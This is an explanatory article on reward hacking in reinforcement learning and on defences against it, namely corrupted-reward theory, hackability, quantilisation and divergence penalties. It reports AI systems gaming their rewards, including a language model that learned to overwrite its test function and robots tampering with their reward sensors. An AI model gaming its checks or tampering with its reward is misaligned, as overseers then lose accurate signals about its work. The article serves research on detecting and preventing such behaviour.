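# Assumptions of a Safe Environment or Safe Reward in Defences Against Reward Hacking, and Their Practical Substitutes

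## What reward hacking is, and what a defence against it has to trust

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a machine-learning system a high score on its training reward while it does worse at the task its designers intended. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by numerical ratings of its actions. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) retells a standard example, in which an agent was trained on a boat-racing game. The agent found a small lagoon where it could score very well by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly, though it lost every race.

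Most defences against reward hacking work only if the designers already have something they can trust, such as a version of the task without the loophole, a correct reward, or a judge who can tell a hack from honest work. People who need a defence often lack these things, so how much a defence assumes matters about as much as how well it performs when its assumptions hold.

### States, actions and returns

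The learning program, or *agent*, acts in an *environment* in steps. At each step, the environment is in some *state* $s$, the agent picks an *action* $a$, and the environment returns a number, the *reward* $r$, and moves to the next state $s'$. A *transition* $(s, a, r, s')$ records one such step. A *trajectory*, or rollout, is the whole sequence of transitions from one run. The agent's *policy* $\pi$ is the rule it uses to choose actions.

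Agents of this kind aim at the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, does the shrinking: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward ten steps away is worth about 60 per cent of the same reward now. Since chance can enter both the policy and the environment, what matters is the average over the trajectories that a policy produces, its expected return:

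$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The subscript $r$ denotes the reward function used to score the policy. The same policy can have a high return under one reward function and a low return under another.

A *value function* $Q(s,a)$ gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The agent has to estimate these values. A common family of methods stores past transitions in a memory (the *replay buffer*), draws small batches from it, and moves the estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$, the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. The policy then favours the actions with the highest estimates. This loop gets information about what the designers want only through $r$, so it can't account for anything they want that $r$ fails to measure.

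### Observed reward and intended reward

It helps to write the designers' wish down as a second reward function, even though in most real cases nobody could actually write it down. The *intended reward*, $R^*$, scores behaviour as the designers want, and the agent never observes it. The *observed reward*, $R$, also called the proxy reward, is the signal that the agent learns from. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, define hacking by comparing the two across a change of policy. An update from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ induces reward hacking if

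$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi).$$

Reward hacking in this sense is an update that raises the observed reward but lowers the intended reward. An agent that gets worse on both is just learning badly, and an agent that gains some undeserved observed reward while serving the designers as well as before isn't hacking.

The definition concerns a change, so the same observed reward can be harmless early in training and harmful later. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, sketch the typical curve, in which observed and intended return rise together for a while, then intended return drops while observed return keeps rising. Updates before the turning point are ordinary learning, and only those after it are hacks.

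Skalse and colleagues define something slightly different, *hackability*, which is a property of a pair of reward functions. A pair is hackable if the two functions rank some two policies in strictly opposite orders. Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1, but the designers reward the robot only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic then earns an observed reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 and is worth 2. The pair is therefore hackable, even if no robot ever exploits it. The update-based definition applies once a robot that used to clean the bedroom and kitchen switches to cleaning only the attic.

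If the designers reward the attic and the bedroom and leave out only the kitchen, no such reversal exists among the robot's choices of rooms. The proxy is incomplete but safe to optimise here, because the kitchen is never worth more to the owner than a room the proxy rewards. Small changes in the rooms' values can make a safe proxy hackable. Suppose instead that the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the proxy gives 1 point per room. This proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen's value rises to 3, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points against 1), but the owner would rather have the kitchen cleaned (3 against 2.5).

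### Three sources of hacks

A hack can start from a badly written reward, as in the boat race. The score counted what it was built to count, but the designers had assumed that hitting targets and winning races would go together.

Reward hacking can also start with a faulty sensor. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reward. Even if the reward is well designed, the sensor mismeasures it in the shower, so the robot has an incentive to stand there.

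The agent can also tamper with the reward channel, the machinery that computes and delivers the reward. The literature often calls this *wireheading*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the hypothetical case of a board-game program that interferes with the sensor counting its score. In more recent experiments, described in the Alignment Forum post *Steering RL Training*, the small language model Qwen3-4B earned reward for solving programming problems, but could also get it by overwriting `run_tests()`, the function that evaluated its solutions. In every run that the experimenters observed, the model learned to do this unprompted within roughly 80 to 100 training steps. It then did so 79 per cent of the time in the evaluation environment.

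These boundaries are debatable. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose reward depends on not seeing any mess, and which might therefore close its eyes. The camera works, and the rule is reasonable while the robot's eyes are open, so the case falls somewhere between a bad reward and a bad sensor. Skalse and colleagues call the line between tampering and other hacks somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering too, provided that the state records its effects. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defends the distinction on practical grounds, since the remedy for tampering is an architecture that prevents the agent from controlling its reward signal. This defence seems right, if limited, because securing the boat's score counter would not have stopped it from circling the lagoon for points.

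The source makes no difference to the agent, though. Everitt and colleagues capture all of these cases with a corruption function, which takes the true reward in each state and returns the observed one. In most states it changes nothing, but in the shower it turns every reward into the maximum. To the agent, which receives only the observed reward, a glitch that gives high reward is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works", as Amodei and colleagues put it.

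### Box Moving

Opryshko and colleagues built a toy environment, Box Moving, that is simple enough to follow all this by hand. It is a *gridworld*, a board of cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time, in this case up or down a corridor. Some cells carry arrows, and when the agent steps on one, a box shifts in the arrow's direction. The designers want the box to go up. When it reaches the top, it jumps back to the centre, so the task never ends and the agent can keep earning reward. Marked cells give ordinary rewards of +1 and −1.

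The environment has three versions. In *Safe*, the corridor contains nothing else, and the agent learns to move the box upward. In *Full*, a faulty reward system gives the agent +5 whenever it presses a cell at the bottom. Pressing that cell repeatedly takes the agent over the down-arrows, which move the box the wrong way. The agent can still raise its return as intended, by stepping back and forth between two up-arrows. In *No-Hack*, the +5 is on the top cell, where collecting it doesn't interfere with moving the box up.

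A rough calculation shows how strong the pull of the tile is. Suppose that one round of either strategy takes two steps, that a round on the up-arrows earns +1, and that a round at the tile earns +5 minus 1 for the box's downward move. (These are simplifying assumptions for the sum, and the environment's exact timing may differ.) At $\gamma = 0.95$, the discount that the experimenters used in their gridworlds, the two strategies compare as follows:

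| Strategy, repeated forever | Observed return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate between two up-arrows | $1/(1-0.95^2) \approx 10.3$ | about 10.3 |
| Keep pressing the +5 tile | $4/(1-0.95^2) \approx 41$ | about −10.3 |

An update from the arrows to the tile quadruples the observed return and turns the intended return negative, so it is a hack by the working definition.

The learner gets there through ordinary learning. While exploring, it presses the tile by chance and stores a transition with a reward of 5. Later batches raise its estimate of the value of pressing the tile. Because each estimate also depends partly on the estimate for the next state, the increase spreads backwards, cell by cell, to the moves that lead to the tile. Once those moves have higher estimates than the up-arrows, the policy switches to them, and this is all it means to say that the agent "prefers" the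 tile. In the experiments of Opryshko and colleagues, the observed return of a standard value-based learner, double deep Q-learning (DDQN), rose in this way while its true performance collapsed.

The No-Hack version tests whether a defence simply discards every surprising reward. An agent that has only experienced Safe would find the +5 surprising in both Full and No-Hack. Such a defence would protect the box in Full, but in No-Hack it would discard a bonus that does the designers no harm. A good defence has to treat the two bonuses differently, although the agent receives +5 in both cases. The filter that Opryshko and colleagues tested on Box Moving tries to distinguish them by where each policy takes the box.

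### What a defence can trust

An agent cannot learn from observed rewards alone that the box should go up. Everitt and colleagues proved that without some assumption about how rewards go wrong, no agent can be sure of doing well. A *trusted input* is anything a defence assumes is correct without checking. Five kinds recur: environments, rewards, policies, data and judges.

If designers had a reward they could trust, they could train on it directly and would not need a defence. Experimenters do this to get a benchmark. Opryshko and colleagues compare their method with an "Oracle", an agent that learns from the intended reward, which they can supply because they wrote the toy environment and know its purpose. Outside the laboratory, designers mostly lack such a reward, which is why they use a proxy.

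Relying on a trusted environment requires assuming less. Everitt and colleagues suggest a set of safe states, for instance those in which the agent is back in the lab, where its makers have made virtually certain that nothing corrupts the reward. But the agent has to work outside those states, and Opryshko and colleagues found that policies from the hack-free setting carried over only imperfectly to the full one. A trusted policy is similarly limited. It may be safe but mediocre, so a defence that keeps the agent near it can also keep the agent from improving.

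A defence that relies on trusted data needs only recorded transitions that are free of hacks, however they were produced. These transitions still contain the observed reward, so they can't show what the intended reward would be where the two differ.

The judge is a person or a program that looks at what the agent did and decides whether it was good. Amodei and colleagues describe the ideal as a user who spends a few hours going over the result in detail. No one can do that for every training example, so designers use signs that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Each of these signs is another proxy that an agent can hack.

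Some of these inputs can be used to produce others. Running any policy in a safe environment produces clean data, and training on a trusted reward produces a trusted policy. Getting a trusted reward from a safe policy is harder, because the policy shows one acceptable way to behave but doesn't show how the designers would score a better one.

| Trusted input | What it would settle if it were available | In Box Moving |
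|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether a high score is honest, since no hack is within reach there | The Safe corridor, which has no +5 tile |
| Reward | Which of any two policies is better, in the full environment as well | A score that counts only the box's movement |
| Policy | At least one acceptable way to behave, which an agent can stay close to | Stepping back and forth between two up-arrows |
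| Data | Which past experience is fit to learn from | Transitions from runs that never touch the tile |
| Judge | Whether a particular run was a hack | A person who sees the box sink while the score climbs |

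## Why observed rewards alone cannot reveal a hack

An agent that learns only from its observed rewards can't find out whether those rewards are correct, however long it trains. Everitt and colleagues proved this with a model that they call the corrupt reward Markov decision process. Each state has an intended reward between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it only after the corruption function $C_s$, which can differ from state to state, has acted on it:

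$$R(s) = C_s\big(R^*(s)\big)$$

Where the reward channel works, $C_s(x) = x$, and in the shower that short-circuits the house robot's sensor, $C_s(x) = 1$ whatever $x$ is.

Corruption is a harder problem than noise. If a sensor reads too high as often as too low, an agent can get close to the right value by averaging over many visits. A corrupt sensor is off in the same direction on every visit, so more visits only make the agent more confident in the wrong value.

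### Every world has a mirror image

A *world* is one combination of intended reward and corruption function. The No Free Lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues concerns an agent that can't rule out any world in advance. They measure the agent's performance in a world by *regret*, how much less undiscounted intended reward its policy collects over $t$ steps than the best policy for that world. The proof takes four steps.

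1. Take any world and build its mirror image. The mirror world has intended reward $1 - R^*(s)$ and corruption function $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. The agent there observes $C_s\big(1-(1-R^*(s))\big) = C_s\big(R^*(s)\big)$, exactly as in the original world.
2. A policy chooses its actions from what the agent has observed, so it behaves identically in both worlds. If it collects $g$ of intended reward over $t$ steps in the original, it collects $t - g$ in the mirror.
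3. Let $M$ be the most that any policy could collect in the original world and $m$ the least. The most that any policy could collect in the mirror is then $t - m$. The policy's regret is $M - g$ in the original and $(t-m)-(t-g) = g - m$ in the mirror. These add up to $M - m$, whatever the policy does.
4. At least one of the two regrets is therefore $(M-m)/2$ or more. Since $M - m$ is the regret of the worst policy in the original world, applying the argument to the world where this gap is widest completes the proof.

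So no policy can bring its worst-case regret below half of the highest regret possible.

Suppose the robot has 100 steps to divide between showering, which has an observed reward of 1 per step, and baking cakes, which has an observed reward of 0.8. In one world, the shower reading is corrupt, and the true rewards are 0 for showering and 0.8 for baking. In a second world, the true rewards are 1 for showering and 0.2 for baking, but a fault raises the baking reading to 0.8.

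| What the robot does | Regret if the shower reading is corrupt | Regret if the cake reading is corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Always showers | 80 | 0 |
| Always bakes | 0 | 80 |
| Divides its time equally | 40 | 40 |

Each row adds up to 80, as step 3 requires. Dividing the time equally gives the smallest worst case, and the robot can do that without looking at its rewards, so by this measure observing them gains it nothing. Exploring more or reasoning about corruption wouldn't help, because step 2 applies to any policy that works from observations.

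### Safe states and a limit on corruption

Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, since an agent that considers every corruption function possible has no reason to connect observed reward with intended reward. The theorem is useful because it makes designers state the connection they are assuming. The natural assumption that the two rewards never differ by more than some small amount fails in the boat race and in the shower, where the observed reward is high and the intended reward is about zero.

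They assume instead that designers can name a set of safe states without corruption, and that at most $q$ of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state, and where good rewards are common. For instance, at least half of the risky states have an intended reward of at least 1/2.

Even a careful agent can do badly under these conditions. The careful agent in the paper is Bayesian. It starts with a *prior* (a probability for each possible world), updates these probabilities on the rewards it observes, and follows the policy with the highest expected intended reward. It treats a high observed reward only as evidence, with no value in itself. By Theorem 16 of the paper, for any $q$ above 1, some sets of worlds meet all the conditions, yet the agent's regret per step in them can reach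 $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of risky states. An ordinary agent that maximises observed reward does just as badly.

Suppose ten risky states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two of them are corrupt. The agent explores them all and settles in the state that looks best given its prior, say the one with a reading of 1.0. The same ten readings could come from a world in which that state is really worth 0.1 and the state with a reading of 0.1 is worth 1. The assumptions allow this world because only two of its states are corrupt, and the agent behaves the same way in it because it sees the same readings. It collects 0.1 per step when it could have had 1. With a hundred states, the loss would be 0.99 per step.

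A more suspicious prior doesn't solve this. An agent that distrusts the highest observed reward and settles for 0.7 does equally badly in a world where the 0.7 is corrupt. (The theorem assumes a prior that ends up favouring a single state, as nearly all priors do.) Safe states don't help either, because in ordinary reinforcement learning an agent sees a state's reward only while it is there. In the proof, every safe state has the lowest possible reward, so the agent learns for certain that it should leave the safe states, but not which other state to go to.

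The result concerns the worst world for a given prior. If designers have good grounds for their prior, such as experience of which readings usually come from faults, the Bayesian agent should do well on average. But the prior is then another input that has to be trusted. Everitt and colleagues also found that choosing at random among high-reward states, a method called quantilisation, limits the loss when corrupt states are rare.

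### Seeing a reward from somewhere else

The Bayesian agent lacks a second view of the same state. Everitt and colleagues call feedback *decoupled* when an agent in one state can observe the reward of another. At each step, the agent sees a reward for a randomly chosen state, or a blank if that state isn't visible from its current one. From the kitchen, the robot could ask a person whether showering is a good use of its time, and the wet sensor in the shower wouldn't affect the answer.

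In this setting, a state counts as corrupt if what the agent observes *from* it is wrong. The assumption is again that no safe state is corrupt and that at most $q$ of the others are.

The paper's example has two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each with an intended reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt ($q = 1$). The agent observes a reward of 0 for $s_1$ and 1 for $s_2$. With ordinary feedback, it has seen each state's reward once, from that state, while with decoupled feedback it has seen both rewards from both states. For each hypothesis about the intended rewards, the table lists the states that would have to be corrupt to explain the agent's observations.

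| Intended rewards of $s_1$ and $s_2$ | Corrupt states needed, ordinary feedback | Corrupt states needed, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | none | none |
| 0 and 0 | $s_2$ | both |
| 1 and 1 | $s_1$ | both |
| 1 and 0 | both | both |

Since only one state may be corrupt, ordinary feedback leaves three hypotheses open and decoupled feedback leaves one.

This depends on the two views agreeing. If the agent had seen 0 and 1 from $s_1$ but 1 and 0 from $s_2$, it would know that one of the two states was corrupt, but not which one. The view from a third state would break the tie. Theorem 19 generalises this by showing that the agent can learn the intended reward of every state if each one is visible either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, at most $q$ of the views are wrong, so the correct ones form a majority. The agent learns the rewards in a finite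 expected number of steps, and under the same conditions the Bayesian agent's regret per step tends to zero.

Ordinary reinforcement learning meets this condition only if no state is corrupt, because the agent gets feedback about each state only while in that state. Everitt and colleagues think two sources of feedback could realistically meet it. Stories, from news reports to novels, can describe any situation, and an agent might encounter them in many states. A human supervisor could also evaluate situations carefully once the agent is back in the lab, which is a safe state. An agent that infers values from a person's actions is less secure, since it learns mainly about states within easy reach.

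Decoupling helps with faults limited to certain places, such as the wet sensor, but it does little about a badly written reward. If the boat's designers used their scoring program from the harbour to evaluate circling the lagoon, they would get the same high score, because every view is wrong in the same way. Everitt and colleagues point out that the No Free Lunch theorem carries over to this case, because an agent can't distinguish a world without corruption from one where all states are consistently corrupt.

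*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies the idea to tampering. The agent learns from feedback on an action sampled independently of the one it carries out. The theoretical guarantee depends on the assumption that tampering affects all queries equally.

### Proxies that are only slightly wrong

Designers might avoid the problem by choosing a proxy that differs from the intended reward but never reverses its ranking of any two policies. In their work on hackability, Skalse and colleagues find that whether such a proxy exists depends on which policies the agent can choose from.

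In their household robot example, the owner values each of three clean rooms at 1, while the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot simply picks a list of rooms, but becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. One random policy cleans the attic half of the time and does nothing else, which earns 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A second cleans the attic 40 per cent of the time and always cleans the kitchen, which earns 0.4 and is worth 1.4. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, but the second is much better for the owner. This can happen because the robot can now give up the kitchen for a 10-percentage-point higher chance of cleaning the attic, rather than only in exchange for a whole attic or bedroom.

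Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can use any *stochastic* policy, meaning one that assigns probabilities to actions, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one is trivial, giving every policy the same return.

A policy's *occupancy measure* records how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward. If the agent can adjust the frequencies slightly in any direction, and the returns under the two rewards don't increase in exactly the same direction, then some small adjustment raises one return and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, since it still has room for small adjustments.

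Policies in a finite set have gaps between them, and Skalse and colleagues proved that non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards exist for such sets, which include the deterministic policies of a finite environment. The proof starts from the intended reward and changes it gradually until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. At that point the altered reward gives both policies equal returns, so it differs from the original without reversing the order of any two policies.

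*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to this theorem the missing condition that the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a reward function can rank them as the intended reward does, reverse them, or tie them, which makes it equivalent to the intended reward, hackable, or trivial, respectively. The correction matters little in practice. A bigger limitation is that the proof starts from the intended reward, so designers who don't have that reward can't use the proof to build a safe proxy.

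The same paper derives the result on stochastic policies from a more general theorem that also covers *world models*, which are learned simulations of how an environment responds to actions. Even if the reward is perfect, a slightly inaccurate simulation will in general rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a simulation as a trusted environment.

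The paper does limit the damage. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the simulation's largest error in the probability of what happens next. Then no two policies can be ranked in opposite orders, by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides, as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.95$ the left side is 20, which is also the highest return possible. If the simulation's probabilities are off by at most one percentage point ($\delta = 0.01$), the condition holds only once $\varepsilon$ reaches about 3.2. A simulation that accurate could still reverse a ranking by about 3 points out of 20. The designers would also have to know $\delta$ to use the guarantee.

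### How typical the worst case is

Results about the worst case may be too pessimistic, because no opponent picks the training environment to defeat the agent. Sensor faults and careless rewards have causes, so they probably follow some pattern. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition of hackability "arguably too strict". It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the only reversal involves an elaborate behaviour with a low observed and a high intended reward that an agent is unlikely to stumble on, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. Other definitions are less strict, including one by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), that is based on how well the proxy and intended rewards correlate under a reference policy.

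In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often optimising a proxy lowers the intended return. They generated many small environments, including gridworlds, branching trees and environments with random transitions. For each, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the intended reward, and blended the two to get proxies at different distances from the intended reward. They then optimised each proxy harder and harder. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the intended return ended below an earlier peak. Nearly all of these pairs of intended and proxy rewards would count as hackable, so hackability is a poor guide to how often hacks occur. The 19.3 per cent figure doesn't estimate the rate in real systems, because designers don't draw their rewards at random.

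Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop by the angle between the two rewards in the space of occupancy measures. As long as the angle is less than 90 degrees and the policy can change freely, following the proxy also improves the intended return. Eventually the policy reaches the limits of what the environment allows and can improve on the proxy only by moving along that boundary, which may lower the intended return.

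The proposed remedy is for designers who know an upper bound on the angle to stop the optimisation before any intended reward within that bound would begin to fall. In the experiments this prevented every drop, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than the designers believed, the policy may in the worst case be as bad as one trained without the precaution.

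Another approach is to assume a particular pattern of corruption. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) assumes that the intended reward changes gradually between neighbouring states, while corrupt readings stick out as spikes. The designers supply a measure of distance between states, and the intended rewards of two states may differ by no more than the distance between them. An algorithm marks states as corrupt, starting with those that break this rule most, until the rest obey it.

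In one gridworld, the intended reward was 10 at the goal in one corner and fell to 6 along the far edges. Two other corners were corrupt and showed a reward of 11 instead of 6, although the cells next to them showed 6 and 7. An ordinary agent went straight to a corrupt corner and earned an average intended reward of 48. The agent with the detection algorithm earned 64, as much as an agent trained on the intended reward, but needed 1.8 times as many episodes. The method also reached 64 in a second gridworld, where the best route led through corrupt cells.

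These results depend on the distance measure. The algorithm will miss a corrupt reward that rises gradually from cell to cell, and it can also wrongly flag a harmless bonus. With a limit of 2 points per step, for instance, it would flag both the +5 tile in the Full version of Box Moving and the harmless +5 in No-Hack.

Some reward errors are systematic but produce no spikes in the observed reward. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) draws on an old result from economics that people with several tasks shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. The paper argues that the same must happen with any AI agent whose evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the true objective. If the evaluation is accurate for everything it measures, an agent that neglects the rest produces no suspicious rewards for Mancuso and colleagues' algorithm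 to detect.

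## Staying close to a policy known to be safe

Designers who can't write down a correct reward often have a policy that behaves acceptably. Traffic engineers can simulate ordinary human drivers, and a company that wants a better chatbot starts from a language model that already writes sensible answers. The most common defence against reward hacking uses such a *reference policy* as its trusted input. The agent can pursue the observed reward but is penalised for behaving differently from the reference policy. Designers usually choose a proxy reward with ordinary behaviour in mind, so the proxy is most likely to fail where behaviour is unusual.

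### Quantilisation

The *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, stays close to a reference policy by choosing only among actions that policy might take. It ranks these actions by their observed reward, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one at random in the same proportions as the reference policy would.

With $q = 0.2$, no action becomes more than five times as likely as under the reference policy. If the reference policy would hack once in 1,000 tries, the quantiliser hacks at most 5 times in 1,000, even if hacks score highest. An agent that maximised the observed reward would then hack every time. The designers need to know only that the reference policy rarely hacks, not what the hack looks like. But they also give up any good strategy that the reference policy would hardly ever try.

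Something similar happens when a developer draws $n$ answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. No answer can become more than $n$ times as likely this way.

### The KL penalty

Developers who train language models from human feedback usually use a softer limit. The observed reward comes from a reward model, which has learned from people's comparisons of answers, and the language model as it stood before this stage of training serves as the reference policy $\pi_0$. The training objective subtracts a penalty from the return:

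$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the actions the new policy takes. For an answer that has become 100 times as likely, this logarithm is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much observed reward the agent must gain to offset one unit of divergence.

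Unlike quantilisation, the KL penalty puts no fixed limit on how likely a hack can become. When the task is to give a single answer, the best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{R/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reference model produces a hack once in 1,000 answers, and the hack scores 10 points more than anything else, the trained model hacks in about 96 per cent of its answers at $\lambda = 1$ and about 13 per cent at $\lambda = 2$. Designers would therefore need to know roughly how much a hack can score to choose a safe weight.

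*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) notes that the KL penalty seems to work well for language models but comes without a guarantee. It proposes replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$ (minus 1) instead of its logarithm. An answer that has become 10,000 times as likely then counts about 100 times as much as one that has become 100 times as likely, while under KL it counts only twice as much. The paper also proposes measuring the divergence on the states a policy visits as well as on its actions.

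### Correlated proxies

The guarantee depends on a definition of a reasonable proxy. The definition must exclude rewards that were never plausible stand-ins for the intended reward, such as its exact opposite, because an agent trained on that would do terribly and nobody would call it hacking. But requiring the proxy to be unhackable would exclude nearly every proxy that designers use.

Laidlaw and colleagues ask only that the proxy and the intended reward go together where the reference policy goes. Let $\mu_0$ be the occupancy measure of the reference policy, and let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{R^*}$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards over the states and actions that it visits. Let $J$ stand, in this definition and in the theorem below, for the return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which makes it an average reward per step. The proxy is *r-correlated* with the intended reward if

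$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\left[\frac{R - J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R}\cdot\frac{R^* - J_{R^*}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{R^*}}\right] = r > 0.$$

In one simulation, a few automated cars share a motorway with human drivers. The intended reward is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so the proxy correlates with the intended reward. Cars trained on average speed alone learned to block the on-ramps. This kept traffic on the motorway moving freely but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do to each other.

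They say that hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower intended return than the reference policy. The update-based definition is stricter because it also counts cases where a policy's intended return rises far above the reference policy's, then falls by half that gain because of a loophole.

Theorem 5.1 of the paper gives the least that the intended return can gain:

$$\frac{J_{R^*}(\pi) - J_{R^*}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{R^*}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \| \mu_0)}\right)$$

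Suppose the correlation is $r = 0.8$ and a policy's observed return is 1.5 standard deviations above the reference. If the chi-squared divergence is 4, the square-root term is $\sqrt{0.36 \times 4} = 1.2$, and the intended return rises by at least $(1.5 - 1.2)/0.8 = 0.375$ standard deviations. If the divergence is 9, the square-root term is 1.8 and the bound is −0.375, so the theorem no longer guarantees any gain. The bound is zero at a divergence of 6.25.

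The bound comes from splitting the proxy into a part that follows the intended reward, with weight $r$, and an uncorrelated remainder, with weight $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A change of behaviour with divergence $\chi^2$ can raise the average of any quantity by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. With $r = 0.8$ and a divergence of 4, the remainder therefore contributed at most $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ to the proxy's gain of 1.5. The intended reward contributed at least the other 0.3, and since each standard deviation of intended reward adds only 0.8 to the proxy, the intended return rose by at least $0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375$ standard deviations.

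These divergences are not large. On a one-step task, a quantiliser that keeps the top fifth of the reference policy's behaviour has a chi-squared divergence of 4, and one that keeps the top tenth has a divergence of 9.

The theorem suggests maximising $J_R(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with $\lambda = \sigma_R\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. It applies only to policies that never do anything the reference policy never does. In Box Moving, a reference policy that steps back and forth between two up-arrows never reaches the +5 tile, so the observed and intended rewards agree everywhere it goes. The correlation is then perfect and the penalty weight is zero, which leaves only the theorem's condition to keep the agent off the tile. A training program that estimates the divergence from samples may not enforce that condition.

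### Similar actions, different states

A policy can choose almost the same actions as the reference policy and still end up in very different states. Suppose that at each step the reference policy has a 0.1 per cent chance of making an irreversible mistake and a trained policy has a 2 per cent chance. The difference at each step is less than two percentage points, but after 100 steps about 10 per cent of the reference policy's runs will have included such a mistake, compared with about 87 per cent of the trained policy's.

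Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the policy monitors blood glucose and gives insulin. The intended reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. A policy trained on the proxy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy, so comparing doses showed little difference. But the patients' typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the occupancy measure detects this because the reference policy rarely visits such levels. They also prove that for almost any penalty on actions alone, no bound like Theorem 5.1 exists.

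The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, since no later states follow. They differ when a language model works through many steps, as it does when it uses tools.

Occupancy measures are hard to compute in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell whether a state and action came from the agent or from the reference policy. They use its output to estimate how much more often the agent reaches that state and takes that action than the reference policy does. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from the reward and alternates between updating the discriminator and the policy.

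They tested the penalties in five environments, including traffic and glucose. The third is a pandemic simulator in which the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy leaves out political costs. In the fourth, a language model is trained on a small reward model, and a larger one stands in for the intended reward. The fifth is a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes but also gets observed reward for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes look watered from there. The table gives the median intended reward over five training runs, with the best weight for each type of penalty.

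| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Best penalty on actions | Best penalty on occupancy | Trained on the intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | equivalent | not tested |
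| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent hacked its reward in every environment. Agents trained with the occupancy penalty beat the reference policy in all four environments where that penalty differs from the action penalty, while those trained with action penalties gained almost nothing in the pandemic and glucose simulators. The language model reached 16.81 with the usual KL penalty, slightly less than the 16.94 it reached with the chi-squared penalty.

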